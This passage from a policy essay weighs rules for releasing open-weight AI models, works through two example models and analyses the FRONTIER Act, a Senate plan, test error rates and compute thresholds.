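Paying for defences is the only one of the five rules that addresses models that are already public. It also works against stolen models, closed models with weak safeguards and foreign models that no American regulator can test. Governments should therefore pay for defences whatever else they do. It is harder to argue that defences are enough by themselves, because they would have to improve at least as fast as open models do. A city government that takes two years to replace its computers will not keep up with developers that release a stronger model every few months.

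### Two models under the five rules

Suppose a university trains a model with 7 billion parameters on 2 trillion tokens, to translate between regional languages. By the usual estimate, this takes

6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^22 FLOP

or about 1,200 times less than the 10^26 FLOP threshold in American state laws.

A company has trained a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP and wants to publish the weights next month. The model is about three months behind the best closed models. In a laboratory trial with harmless materials, novices who used a copy of the model that didn't refuse requests completed a key step in making a pathogen three times as often as novices who used the internet and older models. The model therefore fails its biology test.

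| Rule | University model | Company's model |
|---|---|---|
| Equal tests | Published; too small to need the tests | Weights stay private; a well-protected service might pass |
| Tiers | Published | A service or sandbox for vetted users, or no release |
| Staged release | Published | Published after a delay, unless the developer cancels |
| Safe harbour | Published | The developer may publish, but the safe harbour does not require or protect it |
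| Defence spending | Published | Published; DNA screening and other defences must cope |

The university can publish under every rule if the law applies its tests only to frontier models. That answers a common fear that oversight would stop academic research on open models. A badly written trigger for the tests could still cause trouble, for instance by making every developer pay for a biology trial that costs more than the university's whole project.

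Equal tests and tiers can both keep the weights of the company's model private, but tiers would more readily let vaccine researchers use the model in a sandbox. The other three rules leave the final decision about release to the company.

Staged release works poorly against biological weapons, because a three-month delay is too short to produce a vaccine. If the model had failed a hacking test instead, a delay might well have been enough. A sensible law could therefore require a delay for models with some hacking abilities and keep weights private for models that give serious help with biological weapons. The company could also retrain the model on filtered data and have it tested again, though retraining could cost nearly as much as the original training.

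### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026, with two more sponsors from each party, according to the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security and give developers more duties as they grow. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes three levels, each adding duties to those of the levels below it.

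| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained a model with more than 10^26 FLOP | Report on each new model's risks; report serious incidents |
| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Safety framework, yearly audit, registration |
| Very large frontier | Also has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Continuing assessment by a licensed outside evaluator |

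These terms come from the July text, to which Trahan proposed revisions in November. The July text has no exemption for open-weight models. It sensibly lists releasing weights as an example of a "substantial modification", so a company that had sold a model as a service would need to publish a new risk report when it released the weights.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) allows a developer to publish its report at the same time as the model, so in the biology case, officials might learn about the failed test only when the weights were already on Hugging Face. A large developer would also have to follow its own safety framework, and could face fines of up to $1 million a day if it published a model that the framework ruled out. But a laboratory that spends $300 million a year on AI would reach only $900 million over three years, so it would need no framework, even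 if it published the strongest open model in the country.

The Commerce Secretary could stop a release by emergency order if a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. That means a present or impending danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The procedure would run as follows:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order, after giving the developer a chance to fix the problem unless there is no time.
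2. The developer has 10 days to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary must decide the case within 30 days of the request.
3. The provisional order expires after 45 days at most, unless the Secretary replaces it with a final order.
4. The final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only with new findings.

A provisional order suits open-weight models better than Anthropic's draft bill, which would require officials to go to court first, because the weights would stay private during the hearing. But no court could review the provisional order before a final one was in place, except on constitutional grounds. A developer would probably bring a constitutional challenge at once, since the Supreme Court's 1965 decision on film licensing required officials to go to a judge quickly.

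The word "imminent" is a problem here, as it is in Anthropic's draft, because an attack might come long after the release. Congress could solve this by stating that the irreversible release of a model that has failed a test counts as an imminent risk.

An emergency order would extend to fine-tuned, compressed and merged versions of the model, and to later models trained largely on its outputs. But it would bind only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knows about the order and acts together with them. A hosting site that kept distributing the file for the developer might be bound, but a stranger who had already downloaded it probably would not.

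The bill treats marginal risk in an unusual way. It disregards information available in similar form elsewhere, unless the only other source is an AI model. A developer therefore couldn't claim this exception by pointing to a rival's open model, and successive releases would not keep raising the baseline. The text is not entirely consistent, because its weapons provision also applies only if a model gives help that is "not publicly available", and a developer could argue that a published model makes such help publicly available.

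Two other provisions would help with staged release. Sharing a model mainly for evaluation doesn't count as deployment, so outside testers could start before the public report was ready. A developer that shares a model confidentially for security reasons may send its report to the Under Secretary and publish it later. The bill would also make emergency orders the only way for the federal government to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. A sudden letter like the one against Fable 5 would be unenforceable if officials gave such a risk as their reason.

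### The Senate plan and the new Congress

Senators John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, summarises a Reuters report on its terms as of mid-September. Developers would have a duty to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of some models it considered unsafe, and a company could challenge the decision in federal court. The bill would override state AI laws. The negotiators had published no text and were still arguing about who would run the safety tests and how much power the government should have.

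A power to block releases could work well for open weights, but much would depend on how the bill defines its terms. It would need to specify whether publishing the weights of a model already sold as a service counts as a second release. The bill would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and Reuters named Google, Anthropic and OpenAI as the American companies that have them. Because the best models from all three are closed, a strict reading could leave out the strongest open models, which are only a few months behind. As with SB 1047, the duty of care raises the difficult question of whether a developer must also guard against what others do with modified copies.

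Democrats take control of Congress in January 2027. Bills that haven't become law by then will lapse, and supporters will have to reintroduce them. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page listed that bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, Kelley (2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's Democratic sponsors, wanted the committee to take it up in September. After the Hugging Face break-in, he also wanted the bill to include rules on containing models during tests. The SAFE AI Act is newer and exists only as a discussion draft.

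The change of control should help Trahan, who will be in the majority. In the Senate, Cruz will lose the chair of the Commerce Committee, and Cantwell could return to it. Cantwell took no part in the talks with Thune and wants more from developers than the FRONTIER Act would require. Under Cantwell's principles, the National Institute of Standards and Technology would write safety standards that had to address open-source models, and government and outside testers would check models continuously. Continuous checks of an open-weight model should include its most popular modified versions, because the original file never changes.

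Roll Call contrasts these principles with the White House's preference for voluntary standards. President Trump can veto any bill, and Democrats would need many Republican votes to override him. A bill with sponsors from both parties therefore has a better chance than a stricter one from Democrats alone. The outside proposals are further from becoming law. The Concordia AI and Z.AI framework is voluntary, and the Centre for Future Generations and the Manhattan Institute can only try to persuade legislators.

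### Unreliable tests and ageing thresholds

Every rule that can block a release depends on tests, which pass some dangerous models and fail some harmless ones. Suppose 10 out of 200 new models are dangerous. A test that catches 80% of dangerous models and fails 10% of harmless ones would pass 2 dangerous models and fail 19 harmless ones.

| | Fail the test | Pass the test |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous models | 8 | 2 |
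| Harmless models | 19 | 171 |

Testing reduces the share of dangerous models among those released from 5% to about 1.2%, but 19 of the 27 models that fail are harmless. A failed first test should therefore lead to a more thorough one, such as a laboratory trial, and not directly to a permanent ban. The two dangerous models that pass are the better argument for staged release, because a developer can still change its mind during the early stages.

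Testers may also disagree about what to measure. Özcan and colleagues compare two reports on AI and biological weapons, one by the US National Academies and one by the research organisation RAND. Both found that the AI systems of the time could not create a biological threat without expert help. But the National Academies concentrated on specialised tools for tasks such as designing proteins, while RAND looked at general language models and saw a much more urgent danger. A legal threshold must specify which kind of model, user and task it covers, or two competent testers could reach opposite verdicts.

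Thresholds based on training compute go out of date as developers learn to train models more efficiently. If the computing needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP today would take

10^26 ÷ 3^2 ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

in two years. The FRONTIER Act requires a review of its thresholds at least every two years but allows the Under Secretary only to raise them. This protects small developers from new duties, but it means that the law would gradually lose sight of cheap, efficient models, including many open ones. Congress should let the threshold move both ways. It could also use compute only to decide which models need a quick first test, and let the results of that test determine the remaining duties.

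### Foreign developers and incumbents

Foreign developers may ignore American rules, which weakens every proposal except spending on defences. The FRONTIER Act applies to companies in "interstate or foreign commerce", which may include Moonshot when it sells to Americans. MacCarthy thinks that the United States should use access to its market as leverage in safety talks with China, and that exempting open models from review gives up that leverage. Z.AI helped write a framework with stricter thresholds for open models, which suggests that some Chinese developers would accept such rules. They may be less willing if a rule makes them lose a lead over a competitor.

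Until there is an agreement, legislators could focus on American models that are more dangerous than anything already available for download. This would impose few costs on a company like Amazon, whose Ergo trails the best Chinese open models.

The complaint that delay favours incumbents is stronger against some rules than others. When Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro, a closed model had reached the same score 64 days earlier. A 90-day wait for approval would have put Moonshot 154 days behind and given customers less reason to choose its model. Equal tests reduce this disadvantage because closed developers have to wait too. Tiers may increase it, since Özcan and colleagues concede that vetting users and running sandboxes takes continuing investment, which a large company can afford more easily than a start-up.

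Governments can keep the tests and still limit the damage to open developers. They can pay for small developers' model evaluations, set a firm deadline after which a developer may publish if officials have not acted, and let the developer sell the model as a service while it waits, as Moonshot did with K3, provided that the service is safe. An open developer would still lose some of the advantage of being new, but that is reasonable for a model that might help someone make a pathogen.
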